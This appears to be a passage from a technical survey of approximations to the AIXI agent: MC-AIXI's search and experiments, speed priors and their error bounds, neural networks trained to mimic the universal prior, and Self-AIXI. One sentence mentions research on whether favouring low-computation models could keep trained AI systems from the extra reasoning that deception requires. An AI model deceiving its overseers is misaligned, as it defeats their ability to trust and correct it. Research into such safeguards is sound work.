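For example, suppose that after 100 visits the search has tried action A 90 times, with a scaled average of 0.6, and action B 10 times, with a scaled average of 0.5. With C = 1, the bounds are about 0.83 for A and 1.18 for B, so the next simulation tries B. With C = 0.1, they are about 0.62 and 0.57, so it tries A. A smaller C therefore gives a deeper, narrower tree.

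ρUCT differs from ordinary UCT in how it treats the model. While a simulation runs, the agent updates its context trees with the imagined percepts as if they were real, and afterwards it undoes these updates. An imagined percept early in the simulation therefore changes the predictions later in the same simulation. This is how the value of information enters the plan, as it did in the earlier example where the agent went right first.

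### What more simulations guarantee

Veness and colleagues state that, as the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to the exact expectimax values and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero. They took this result from the 2006 work on UCT. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out that the original proof is incomplete. The rewards that the search records at an inner node depend on its choices further down, which change as the search goes on. The proof treated certain dependent quantities as independent and concluded that large errors become exponentially rare, which is unlikely to be true.

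Shah and colleagues repaired the result by replacing the bonus √(ln T / Tₐ) with one that grows as T^(1/4) / √Tₐ. After a million visits, the numerator is about 32 instead of 3.7, so the search returns to neglected actions far more often.

According to Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), this repair covers only searches in which each action has one possible outcome, while the percepts in MC-AIXI's simulations are random. Their paper, *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extends the repair to random outcomes with fixed probabilities. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann, 2024) had already proved convergence for a related algorithm that also averages rewards differently. Since MC-AIXI restores its context trees after each simulation, the percept probabilities at each node of the search tree are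 fixed. The guarantee should therefore hold for ρUCT with the larger bonus, though Veness and colleagues did not run that version.

UCT is guaranteed to converge in the limit, but it can need so many simulations that the guarantee is almost useless in practice. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a contrived example in which the player can either stop or go on at each of 20 steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 19/20, stopping at the second gives 18/20, and so on down to 0, but never stopping gives 1. The rewards that the search finds at first favor stopping early. Even with an exploration bonus larger than the logarithmic one, UCT needs more than 10^156837 simulations to find the reward of 1, and it needs even more with the logarithmic bonus.

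Veness and colleagues also argue that MC-AIXI is self-optimising in environments that are stationary, n-Markov and ergodic, which means that its long-run average reward approaches the best achievable. In an ergodic environment, some way of acting makes every possible situation keep recurring, so no mistake is permanent. The restriction matters because AIXI explores too little to have such a guarantee in all computable environments.

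"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" acknowledges that its argument "isn't completely rigorous". The underlying theorem requires models that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the probabilities at the leaves can take a continuum of values. The paper suggests replacing each leaf's estimator with a fine grid of possible probabilities, which seems reasonable.

A larger gap is that the theorem is about an agent that plans to the end of its life in every cycle. An agent that lives for 50,000 cycles would have to plan 50,000 cycles ahead in its first cycle. In the experiments, MC-AIXI planned between 2 and 12 cycles ahead, so the theorem doesn't cover the tested agent.

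### The 2010 experiments

The tests used eight small problems with known optimal play, and the agent started each without knowing the rules. In the 1d-maze and the 4×4 Grid, it searched for a rewarding cell. Every observation was the same, so it had to infer its position from its own moves. In the Cheese Maze, it was a mouse that sensed only the walls around it. In Tiger, it chose between two doors, with gold behind one (reward 10) and a tiger behind the other (−100). It could also listen, which gave a reward of −1 and indicated the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time. It also played noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeated rock after winning with it, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against an opponent who played an equilibrium strategy.

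In each test, the agent first gathered experience, running 500 simulations per cycle whenever it planned its move. Veness and colleagues then switched off random exploration and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles, with different numbers of simulations. The table shows the resources they needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on a machine with two four-core processors.

| Problem | Horizon (cycles) | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move |
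|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese Maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4×4 Grid | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The problems differ in how much they depend on the agent's search and on its learned model. Tiger needs a lot of search but only moderate experience. Kuhn poker needs almost no search but takes 5 million cycles, or nearly six days even at 0.1 seconds each. It probably needs so much experience because the best possible play earns only 1/18 of a chip per round on average, so the agent has to detect small differences between strategies in very noisy results.

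"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" compares MC-AIXI with two earlier agents that also learn a model from the history. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a state whenever a statistical test finds that its histories lead to different future rewards. Active-LZ predicts with the Lempel–Ziv data compression method and provably approaches optimal play in n-Markov environments. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on all eight problems.

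U-Tree did well on most of them, but its tests for splitting states made it slow. No public version of U-Tree existed, so the authors wrote and tuned their own, and another version might have done better. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it couldn't play noughts and crosses at all, because it has to go through every possible percept in each cycle. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper by four of the same authors, reports that an earlier MC-AIXI played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ was still suboptimal after 100 million.

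Another experiment measured the search tree's contribution by replacing ρUCT with a one-step planner, which tries each next action many times, follows it with random actions and takes the action with the best average result. The scores were identical or nearly so on six of the eight problems. ρUCT was somewhat better in rock-paper-scissors, scoring 0.25 per cycle against 0.20. In Extended Tiger, ρUCT scored 3.97 and the one-step planner scored −0.97.

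In Extended Tiger, the agent begins on a chair and must stand up before it can open a door, but listening helps only while it is sitting. The gold is worth 30. After two sounds from the same side, the agent can be about 97% sure where the tiger is, so standing up and opening the other door is worth about 26, minus the penalty for standing. The one-step planner misses this because it evaluates standing up by assuming that random actions follow. Those actions open the tiger's door as often as the other one, for an average of (30 − 100) / 2 = −35, so the planner gives standing up a low value however much the agent has heard. It scored −0.97, close to the −1 it would get by listening forever. In plain Tiger, opening a door is itself the first action, so the planner does use what the agent has heard, and it scored 1.11 against 1.12 for ρUCT.

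Only one of the eight problems gives strong evidence that the search tree matters. Veness and colleagues think this is because their test problems depend more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. The experiments are therefore better evidence for CTW than for ρUCT.

The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent doesn't know the maze. It senses the walls next to it, ghosts and food in a direct line of sight, and whether food is nearby. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knows the optimal strategy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with more experience and with more simulations. It did not learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

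These settings may explain the agent's behavior in empty corridors. Each cycle of Pacman adds 26 bits to the history, so a 96-bit context holds less than four cycles. The planning horizon was four cycles. In an empty corridor, the agent can't use what it saw before entering to make predictions, and it can't plan as far as the exit.

Newer agents have replaced one or both halves of MC-AIXI, although a textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) still uses context tree weighting (CTW) and sampled search to approximate AIXI. For example, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that a CTW agent without planning did better than MC-AIXI on three of these problems when computing time was short.

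### What the limits brought back

The first of the two main limitations that Veness and colleagues name is the restricted model class. MC-AIXI does badly if no suffix tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and it needs a prohibitive amount of experience if only a very large tree does. They considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. A context of 96 bits holds only four pixels of an ordinary colour image. Each leaf learns only from its own counts, so what the agent learns in one context doesn't help it in a similar one.

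Even very simple environments can fall outside the model class. One example is an environment that gives a reward every hundredth cycle and nothing otherwise. A short program can count to 100, so AIXI would soon predict each reward. If a cycle takes 4 bits, as in the 4×4 Grid, a 96-bit context covers only the last 24 cycles. Once the last reward is further back than that, the remaining cycles can all look alike to MC-AIXI, and it would give each of them about a 1 in 76 chance of a reward, however long it ran.

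MC-AIXI is also limited in how it explores, because it considers the value of information only within a short planning horizon, whereas AIXI considers it over its whole future.

For instance, suppose an action reduces the current reward by 10 and has an even chance of revealing something that adds 1 to the reward in every later cycle. An agent that looks m cycles ahead expects to gain ½ · (m − 1) − 10, which is positive only if m is at least 22. With a horizon of 12, the agent expects to lose 4.5 and declines. Because the horizon moves forward with the agent, the agent makes the same calculation in the next cycle and declines again, even if a million cycles remain.

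A longer horizon would solve this, but "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" says that the full Bayesian solution is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small. The experiments used hand-tuned random exploration instead. During the learning phase, MC-AIXI ignored its planner and acted randomly in cycle t with probability ε · γ^t, with ε and γ chosen for each problem. In the 1d-maze, this probability fell below 1% within 500 cycles. In Extended Tiger it was still 60% after 50,000 cycles, so almost four fifths of the agent's actions up to then were random. The planner can still choose to explore when the information pays off quickly, as it does when listening for the tiger, but most of the experience behind the Extended Tiger result came from random actions.

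Besides the constants ε and γ, the experimenters chose the depth D, the horizon and the number of simulations. They described their depths and horizons as a compromise, for each problem, between the agent's ability and its computing time. The number of simulations needed for near-optimal play ranged from 250 for Kuhn poker to 25,000 for Tiger. The experimenters found these numbers by running MC-AIXI, which had no way to work them out itself.

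The upper confidence bound is a partial exception. The agent's model and history already determine the value of each action, so uncertainty about that value is logical uncertainty. The bonus addresses it by directing simulations towards actions that the search has rarely tried. But the rule only allocates a fixed amount of computation. It doesn't account for whether another simulation is worth the computing time, so MC-AIXI runs all 500 simulations even if the best action is clear after 50. Choosing the number rationally requires a different kind of calculation.

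The simulated futures also leave out this budget. They contain actions and percepts, but not the searches the agent will run to choose its later actions. They would be the same if the agent could run ten times as many simulations tomorrow, so its planner assigns no value to a faster computer.

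## Speed priors: counting running time against a hypothesis

MC-AIXI is fast enough to run because it drops almost all of the environment programs that AIXI considers. A speed prior keeps them all but gives less weight to programs that are longer or take longer to run.

The exchange rate between bits and steps comes from Leonid Levin. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x), over every program p that prints x

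where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of program. This rate matches Levin search, in which a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps finishes after about 2^ℓ · t steps of the search. Kt is the logarithm of this number for the program that gets there first.

Levin complexity penalizes a program for its running time, whereas AIXItl sets a fixed limit. Under a limit of a million steps, a program that takes exactly a million is counted without penalty, but one that takes a single step more is excluded. Researchers still use both approaches, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines both. Fixed limits have a theoretical drawback, because complexity under fixed limits on time and memory lacks the universal properties of the unlimited kind, according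 to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025).

### Schmidhuber's prior and the cheap world

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned Levin's idea into a prior. It uses an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of at most i bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives phase i the weight 2^(−i):

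S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the inner sum runs over every program p that prints x in phase i

One can also sample from this prior by tossing coins. The sampler tosses a coin until it lands heads, and allows 2^i steps if that took i tosses. It then runs a program whose bits are also decided by coin tosses, and halves the remaining time whenever the program reads a new bit. Each bit counts against a program twice, because the coin has to match it and because reading it halves the remaining time.

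Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the speed prior gives a program of length ℓ and running time t a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. They call this prior S_Fast and propose a variant, S_Kt, that counts length only once, giving a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t.

Schmidhuber derived S_Fast from the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he argues for this by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes on limited resources. FAST would be the most efficient way to do this, and the programmer would be less likely to run a computation the more resources it needed. An observer inside one of these universes should therefore expect it to be one that takes little computation. In a lecture published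 as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares this to the data on a personal computer, most of which took microseconds to compute, while a few files took hours and very few took days.

Nobody has evidence of such a programmer, and the files on a computer take little time to compute partly because people don't wait for slow computations. The argument also needs the strong assumption, which Schmidhuber acknowledges, that a deterministic program produces the observations themselves. Solomonoff assumed only that their probabilities are computable. But one can use a speed prior without accepting this story, and judge the prior by its predictions.

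### Two programs that fit the same data

Suppose program A is 20 bits long and takes n³ steps to print the first n bits of the data. Program B is 30 bits long and takes n steps. Both have matched every bit so far, but they predict different values for the next one.

| Prior | Bits seen | Weight of A | Weight of B | Heavier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Any number | 2^(−20) | 2^(−30) | A, by a factor of 1,024 |
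| S_Kt | 128 | 2^(−41) | 2^(−37) | B, by a factor of 16 |
| S_Kt | 4,096 | 2^(−56) | 2^(−42) | B, by a factor of 16,384 |
| S_Fast | 128 | 2^(−61) | 2^(−67) | A, by a factor of 64 |
| S_Fast | 4,096 | 2^(−72−4) | 2^(−72) | B, by a factor of 16 |

AIXI would predict A's next bit, while a predictor using S_Kt would predict B's. S_Fast also comes to rank B above A, but only after 1,024 bits instead of 32, because it counts B's ten extra bits of program length twice.

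The ratio of A's weight to B's changes here even though both programs have been right every time, because A's running time grows faster than B's. Under the universal prior, the ratio for two such programs changes only when one of them makes a mistake. Under both speed priors, if some program prints the data in f(n) steps, the combined share of all programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) shrinks towards zero.

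The predictor can still learn A if A is the true program. B eventually makes a wrong prediction and drops out, as does every other fast program that contradicts the data. Until then, the predictor makes errors because it prefers faster programs.

### How many errors the preference costs

For deterministic data, the argument behind AIXI's prediction bound also applies, with 2^(−ℓ)/t as the lower limit on the weight of the observed string. If the predictor always picks the next bit with more weight under S_Kt, each error at least halves the weight of the observed string, so the predictor makes at most ℓ + log₂ t errors.

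If the true program is 1,000 bits long and takes n³ steps, there are at most 1,060 errors in the first million bits. The same argument gives a limit of 1,000 for the universal prior, so counting running time adds only 60. The limit for S_Fast is about 2,060.

Filan and colleagues prove more generally that S_Kt can learn random processes. Their condition is that the true distribution μ is estimable in polynomial time, which means that some polynomial-time program calculates its probabilities up to a constant factor. Let L be the expected loss over the first n bits of a predictor that knows μ. The predictor based on S_Kt then has an expected loss of at most

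L + 2D + 2√(L · D), where D grows at most in proportion to log n

Even when L is proportional to n, as it is for coin tosses, the extra loss grows no faster than √(n log n), so the average extra loss per bit shrinks towards zero.

The proof doesn't work for S_Fast. A program that prints n coin tosses must contain about n bits, and S_Fast counts each of them twice. The proof therefore guarantees the string a weight of only about 2^(−2n), although its true probability is 2^(−n), and the resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no such guarantee for random data, but haven't proved it. Leike also knew of no comparable result for S_Fast.

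### The price of computing a speed prior

S_Kt has the better guarantee but takes much longer to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that the times in the table are enough to approximate each prior to within any chosen relative error.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| Data that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial in n | Exponential in a power of n |

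Their method runs FAST phase by phase until the programs it hasn't yet counted have too little total weight to matter. With S_Fast, the weight left after k phases is at most 2^(−k), so a string of 20 bits needs about 40 phases, ignoring smaller terms. With S_Kt, programs longer than k bits can together still have a weight of about 1/k, so the same string needs millions of phases, each taking twice as long as the one before.

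The polynomial time in the table hides a large constant that includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program that generates the data. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60.

No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior on all strings. If one could do so for S_Kt, it could be used to build a sequence whose next bit is always the one with less weight. This sequence would also take only polynomial time to compute, so a predictor using S_Kt should make few errors on it. But the predictor would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction. Filan and colleagues use a similar argument for S_Fast. Similarly, the universal prior can predict every computable sequence and therefore cannot be computable itself. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

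Fixing a time limit avoids this contradiction by making the method less general. Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which runs in polynomial time but requires the user to choose the polynomial in advance. Vovk's method can fail on data that take longer to compute than the chosen polynomial allows.

Work on cryptography suggests that contrived sequences aren't the only ones that cause trouble. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), the probabilities of a time-bounded universal distribution can, roughly speaking, be computed efficiently only if one-way functions don't exist. The paper avoids this problem by using a learning method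 that only needs approximate samples from the distribution. Its distribution has a fixed time limit, so the result doesn't transfer directly to S_Kt.

### AIXI with a speed prior

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) replaced AIXI's universal prior with S_Fast and called the resulting agent AIS. He states that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if S_Fast dominates the true environment, meaning that S_Fast gives every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. S_Fast dominates a narrower class of environments than AIXI's prior does, and the claim concerns predictions, not rewards. The bounds of Filan and colleagues are for a predictor that doesn't act. Even if they carry over to an agent, they would not solve AIXI's problem of exploring too little.

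*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a more concrete agent, AIXI-Spd. It uses a simplified prior that includes only programs exactly as long as the data and stops FAST after a fixed number of phases, with no guarantee of coming close to S_Fast. With m cycles of n bits each, choosing an action takes time of the order of

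(number of observations × number of actions)^m · (nm)⁴ · 2^(nm)

For 16 observations, 2 actions and 10 cycles of 4 bits, this comes to about 3 × 10^33 steps, or 100 million years at 10^18 steps a second. A quantum computer could reduce the factor of 2^n in calculating the prior for an n-bit string to 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. The agent also keeps AIXI's full expectimax tree, which a speed prior does not shrink.

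### What if the world is expensive?

The obvious objection to speed priors is that the real world may take a long time to compute. Known methods for simulating a general quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Schmidhuber accepts this conflict and predicts that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, and that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, come from a fast pseudorandom generator that nobody has found yet. A large quantum computer that worked well would be evidence against his view, but the prediction about randomness is harder to test, since he concedes that no one can refute it within any fixed time.

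He answers a milder form of the objection by saying that the world need not be computed in the best possible way. Even if the Great Programmer used an inefficient program or a different computer, S_Fast would still dominate the resulting distribution and predict well.

A stronger reply is that S_Kt penalizes only the logarithm of running time. If each bit of the agent's observations takes 10^100 steps to compute, the limit on errors under S_Kt rises by only log₂(10^100), or about 332. A world can therefore take an enormous amount of computation and still be learnable, as long as the computation doesn't grow too fast with the length of the data.

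The relevant running time is also the time needed to predict the percepts, not to simulate everything behind them. Following every molecule in a gas is infeasible, but an agent that sees only a pressure gauge can do well with a statistical model that is fast to compute. S_Kt covers this case because its guarantee includes random processes.

These replies fail if the time needed to compute the percepts grows exponentially. If the first n bits take 2^n steps, the limit on errors becomes ℓ + n, which is more than the number of bits. An agent that watched the output of ever larger quantum computers might face this problem. A speed prior therefore gives up a guarantee that AIXI would still have there.

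### The cost of the world and the cost of thought

The time t in a speed prior is the number of steps a hypothetical environment program takes, not the time the agent spends computing, and the two can be very different.

Suppose an environment multiplies two large primes, shows the agent the product and reveals the primes in the next cycle. A program that already contains the primes does this quickly, so a speed prior reduces its weight only slightly for running time. The agent, however, has to factor the product to predict the next percept. An ideal agent with a speed prior would name the primes at once, as AIXI would, because the prior does not count the time the agent spends on its own calculations.

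Other models do account for the agent's own thinking. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, review models that penalize an agent for the computation it uses and models that cap that computation, for example by treating the agent as a finite automaton. In AI safety, the term "speed prior" can also refer to computation by the system itself. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses whether favouring trained models that compute little could prevent the extra reasoning that deception requires.

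AIS weights hypotheses by how long they take to run, but it does not account for its own running time, so a faster processor would not change the weight of any hypothesis or the value of any action. To run AIS, the designer must still choose how accurately to approximate the prior, and that choice determines how many phases of FAST the agent runs before it acts.

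## Learned approximations: neural predictors and agents that predict themselves

A speed prior changes the weight of each program, but the predictor still has to run the programs and add up their weights for every prediction. A neural network can do most of this computation in advance. The designer trains it on a very large number of sequences, and it then makes each prediction in one pass through its layers, without listing any hypotheses. Researchers call this amortizing the computation, because a large amount of computation during training lets each later prediction use very little.

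### Sampling what nobody can compute

No program can calculate the universal prior, but sampling from it is easy. A universal computer given coin flips as its program prints each string with exactly the probability that AIXI's sum over programs gives it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train neural networks on strings sampled this way.

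Before each symbol of a sampled sequence, the network outputs a probability for every possible symbol. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next, and training adjusts the network to lower its average loss.

Suppose only two programs print sequences starting with 0101. One is 3 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 5 bits long and continues with 1. Random sampling produces the shorter program four times as often, so after 0101 the network's average loss is lowest if it gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and 1 a probability of 0.2. The mixture predicts the same probabilities, but the network learns them from frequencies, without anyone calculating weights or applying Bayes' rule.

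Training then stops, but the network still adapts to each new sequence, because its predictions depend on all the symbols so far. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment with coins of different biases. The trained networks matched the exact Bayesian predictions, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails.

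In practice, one has to limit the programs' length, running time and output length. As these limits and the number of samples grow, the frequencies in the training data converge to the universal prior. The network's predictions also converge to this prior if the network can represent it and training finds the right settings. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these two assumptions unrealistic.

Another difficulty is that most random programs print something dull. In the programming language used for the experiments, only about 0.02% produced an irregular pattern. Drawing the programs from almost any other computable distribution still provably gives a universal prior, as long as every finite program keeps some probability. Choosing each instruction with probabilities that depend on the previous two raised the share of irregular patterns to 2.5%. The networks in the experiments were trained without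 this improvement.

### What the networks learned

The language had seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five types of network. Four were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one symbol to the next: a plain version, one with a stack for memory, one with a tape, and the LSTM, which is designed to remember for longer. The fifth was the transformer, which looks back over the whole sequence. They trained three sizes of each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. They also repeated the experiment with two other kinds of data.

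| Training and test data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random suffix trees up to 24 levels deep | CTW, the exact solution | The largest transformer matched CTW, and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Outputs of random programs | An upper bound on the universal mixture's loss | All networks beat the bound, and larger ones generally did better |

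The first result is the most informative because CTW gives the exact answer. In the third, the bound comes from the length of the program that printed each sequence, after removing unnecessary instructions. The universal mixture's loss is no higher than this bound, and may be much lower because the mixture also includes every other program with the same output. A network's loss can therefore be below the bound but still far above the mixture's.

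Networks trained only on random programs also transferred some of what they learned to the other two kinds of data, although their accuracy on the algorithmic tasks improved only slightly.

The match with CTW, which works at any length, holds only for sequences of the length used in training. On sequences four times as long, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and the LSTMs' more gradually.

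The number of layers also limits what a network can compute in one pass. The largest transformer had six layers, so it could not imitate a program's 1,000 steps one by one and had to rely on shortcuts, which exist for some computations. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest letting a model write out intermediate steps as another way to add computation, but this moves part of the work back from training to prediction.

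### A small average error can hide a large one

The total prediction error of AIXI's mixture is bounded in every computable environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of this guarantee holds for a network that only approximates the mixture. Let the network's excess loss η be the number of bits by which its expected total loss on the training distribution exceeds the mixture's.

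In the prior-weighted average over all environments, the network's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2. But in a single environment whose shortest program has K bits, the excess can be on the order of η · 2^K. Li and Teng prove that the excess is this large in infinitely many environments, however small η is.

Their proof uses a rare opening, with probability q under the mixture, and a network that matches the mixture everywhere except on the N binary symbols after that opening, where it always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and only a fraction q of all sequences reach them, so the excess loss is at most qN. If η is 0.01 bits and N is 256, the opening can have a probability of up to 1 in 25,600. In an environment that always starts this way, the network's predictions would be no better than chance for all 256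 symbols. For an opening with probability 2^(−30), N could be more than ten million. By comparison, the mixture's total error in a 30-bit environment is at most about 21, ignoring the constant.

An excess loss of about this size is realistic. Genewein and colleagues report that, for coins whose bias changes at unknown times, trained networks came within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact solution over 256 symbols. Li and Teng's worst case is contrived, and training need not produce it. But training does little to correct errors after rare openings, because an opening with probability 2^(−30) will most likely never occur in a sample of 64 million sequences.

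One remedy is to train more on the environments that matter. If 1% of the training data comes from a chosen family of environments and η is again 0.01, Li and Teng's bound on the average extra error within that family, compared with an ideal predictor made for it, is about 9. However, the designer has to know in advance which environments will matter, and the universal prior was supposed to make that unnecessary.

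*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) also tries to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network, but applies it to visual puzzles without training it on other data first. This avoids dependence on a training distribution. The network has to do all its learning while working on a puzzle, so the computation used for one puzzle doesn't reduce the amount needed for later ones.

### From prediction to action

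A trained network could replace CTW inside a planning agent, but the designer has to be careful about how the network treats actions. In AIXI's formula, actions are inputs, and only percepts change the programs' weights. A network trained on recordings of other agents instead learns to predict actions and percepts as one stream.

Suppose a network is trained on records of doctors who gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and the records don't include how the patients looked. If the network then chooses the strong drug itself, it will treat that choice as evidence that the patient is very ill and predict a bad outcome. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. To avoid it, the network must be trained on the consequences of its own actions.

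Training can also replace some of the planning. The chess transformer mentioned earlier learned from 10 million games whose positions the engine Stockfish had evaluated. Genewein and colleagues list its Elo rating next to those of networks that can play with or without search. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Without search | With 400 simulations per move |
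|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero's value network | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | 2418 | 2858 |

The transformer played well without search. But search added 478 rating points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, so each would be expected to score more than 90% against its own network playing without search. Computation at decision time therefore still improved play after extensive training.

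### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own next moves

Expectimax is slow because it looks for the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and co-authors introduced in 2023, predicts its future actions instead. Besides AIXI's mixture ξ over environments, it keeps a mixture ζ over policies, which are rules giving the probability of each action after each history. In each cycle, it does the following:

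1. For each available action, calculate the expected total reward of taking it now and then acting as ζ predicts.
2. Take the action with the highest expected reward.
3. Receive the percept, and update the weight of each environment according to how well it predicted that percept.
4. Update the weight of each policy according to how well it predicted the action just taken.

Genewein and colleagues write the quantity in step 1, for history h and action a, as

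Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a), over every policy π and environment ν

where ω and w are the current weights and Q(π, ν, h, a) is the expected reward of taking a and then following π in environment ν. The action chosen in step 2 is at least as good, by this estimate, as acting the way ζ predicted. Step 4 then shifts ζ towards the better choice, so later estimates assume a better policy. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent improves its value estimates step by step from experience.

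Suppose the agent plays the earlier two-cycle game many times. Left always gives 4, while right gives 2 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, with a new draw for each game. Let p be the probability, according to ζ, that the agent will choose the better action in the second cycle. Then going left first is worth 7.6 + 0.4p, and going right first is worth 6 + 2.8p.

AIXI assumes that it will always choose well later, so it sets p to 1 and goes right, for an expected value of 8.8. If Self-AIXI starts with p = 1/2, it values left at 7.8 and right at 7.4, so it goes left. Self-AIXI gains little from information that it doesn't expect to use well, so it switches to right only once p exceeds 2/3.

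In the second cycle there is nothing left to plan, so the agent always chooses well, and observing this raises p. But an agent that always goes left first never observes what it does after going right. Its prediction for that case may stay wrong unless the policies in ζ generalize from one situation to the other. Kim and Lee solve this by adding a small, constant probability of acting randomly.

The calculation is easier to compute because it contains no maximum over later actions. An agent with usable versions of both mixtures can simulate complete futures, drawing its own actions from ζ, and average their total rewards. If these totals lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 simulations give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many cycles ahead they run. The average estimates the value of the policy the agent predicts it will follow, which may not be the best one. The agent therefore needs experience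 to improve its policy, whereas AIXI would find the best policy by planning.

### An agent that must be among its own hypotheses

Catt and co-authors prove that the expected difference between the best achievable value and Self-AIXI's value, both measured by ξ, shrinks to zero. The result depends on a realizability assumption, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes as requiring the set of policies in ζ to include an optimal one. The proof also relies on the set containing Self-AIXI's own policy.

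This is hard to arrange because Self-AIXI's policy depends on ζ, and therefore on the whole set. For example, if ζ includes all computable policies and the agent uses the universal mixture over environments, the policy calculated from these two mixtures is not guaranteed to be computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) objects that the original work never constructed a suitable set. One can be constructed with reflective oracles, a mathematical device for programs that reason about each other.

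Kim and Lee think some further assumptions in the original proof are unjustified. They prove instead that the version with random exploration eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable value. The margin can't shrink to zero because the agent never stops acting randomly.

Self-AIXI also treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it doesn't use its own actions as evidence about the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and use one mixture over programs that produce both actions and percepts. An agent playing against its own copy can then treat its choice as evidence of what the copy will do. They point out that current AI agents built on foundation models also predict actions and percepts jointly.

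Wyeth and Hutter identify a risk of joint prediction using an environment in which every percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the universal joint predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and it is unknown whether an agent of this kind would ever produce one. In deterministic environments, rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to one removes the problem, and a neural network's output probabilities already sum to one.

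### Doing without a model of the world

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also drops the environment mixture. It directly predicts each action's return, the discounted sum of rewards over the next H cycles, and takes the action with the highest expected return. They compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI.

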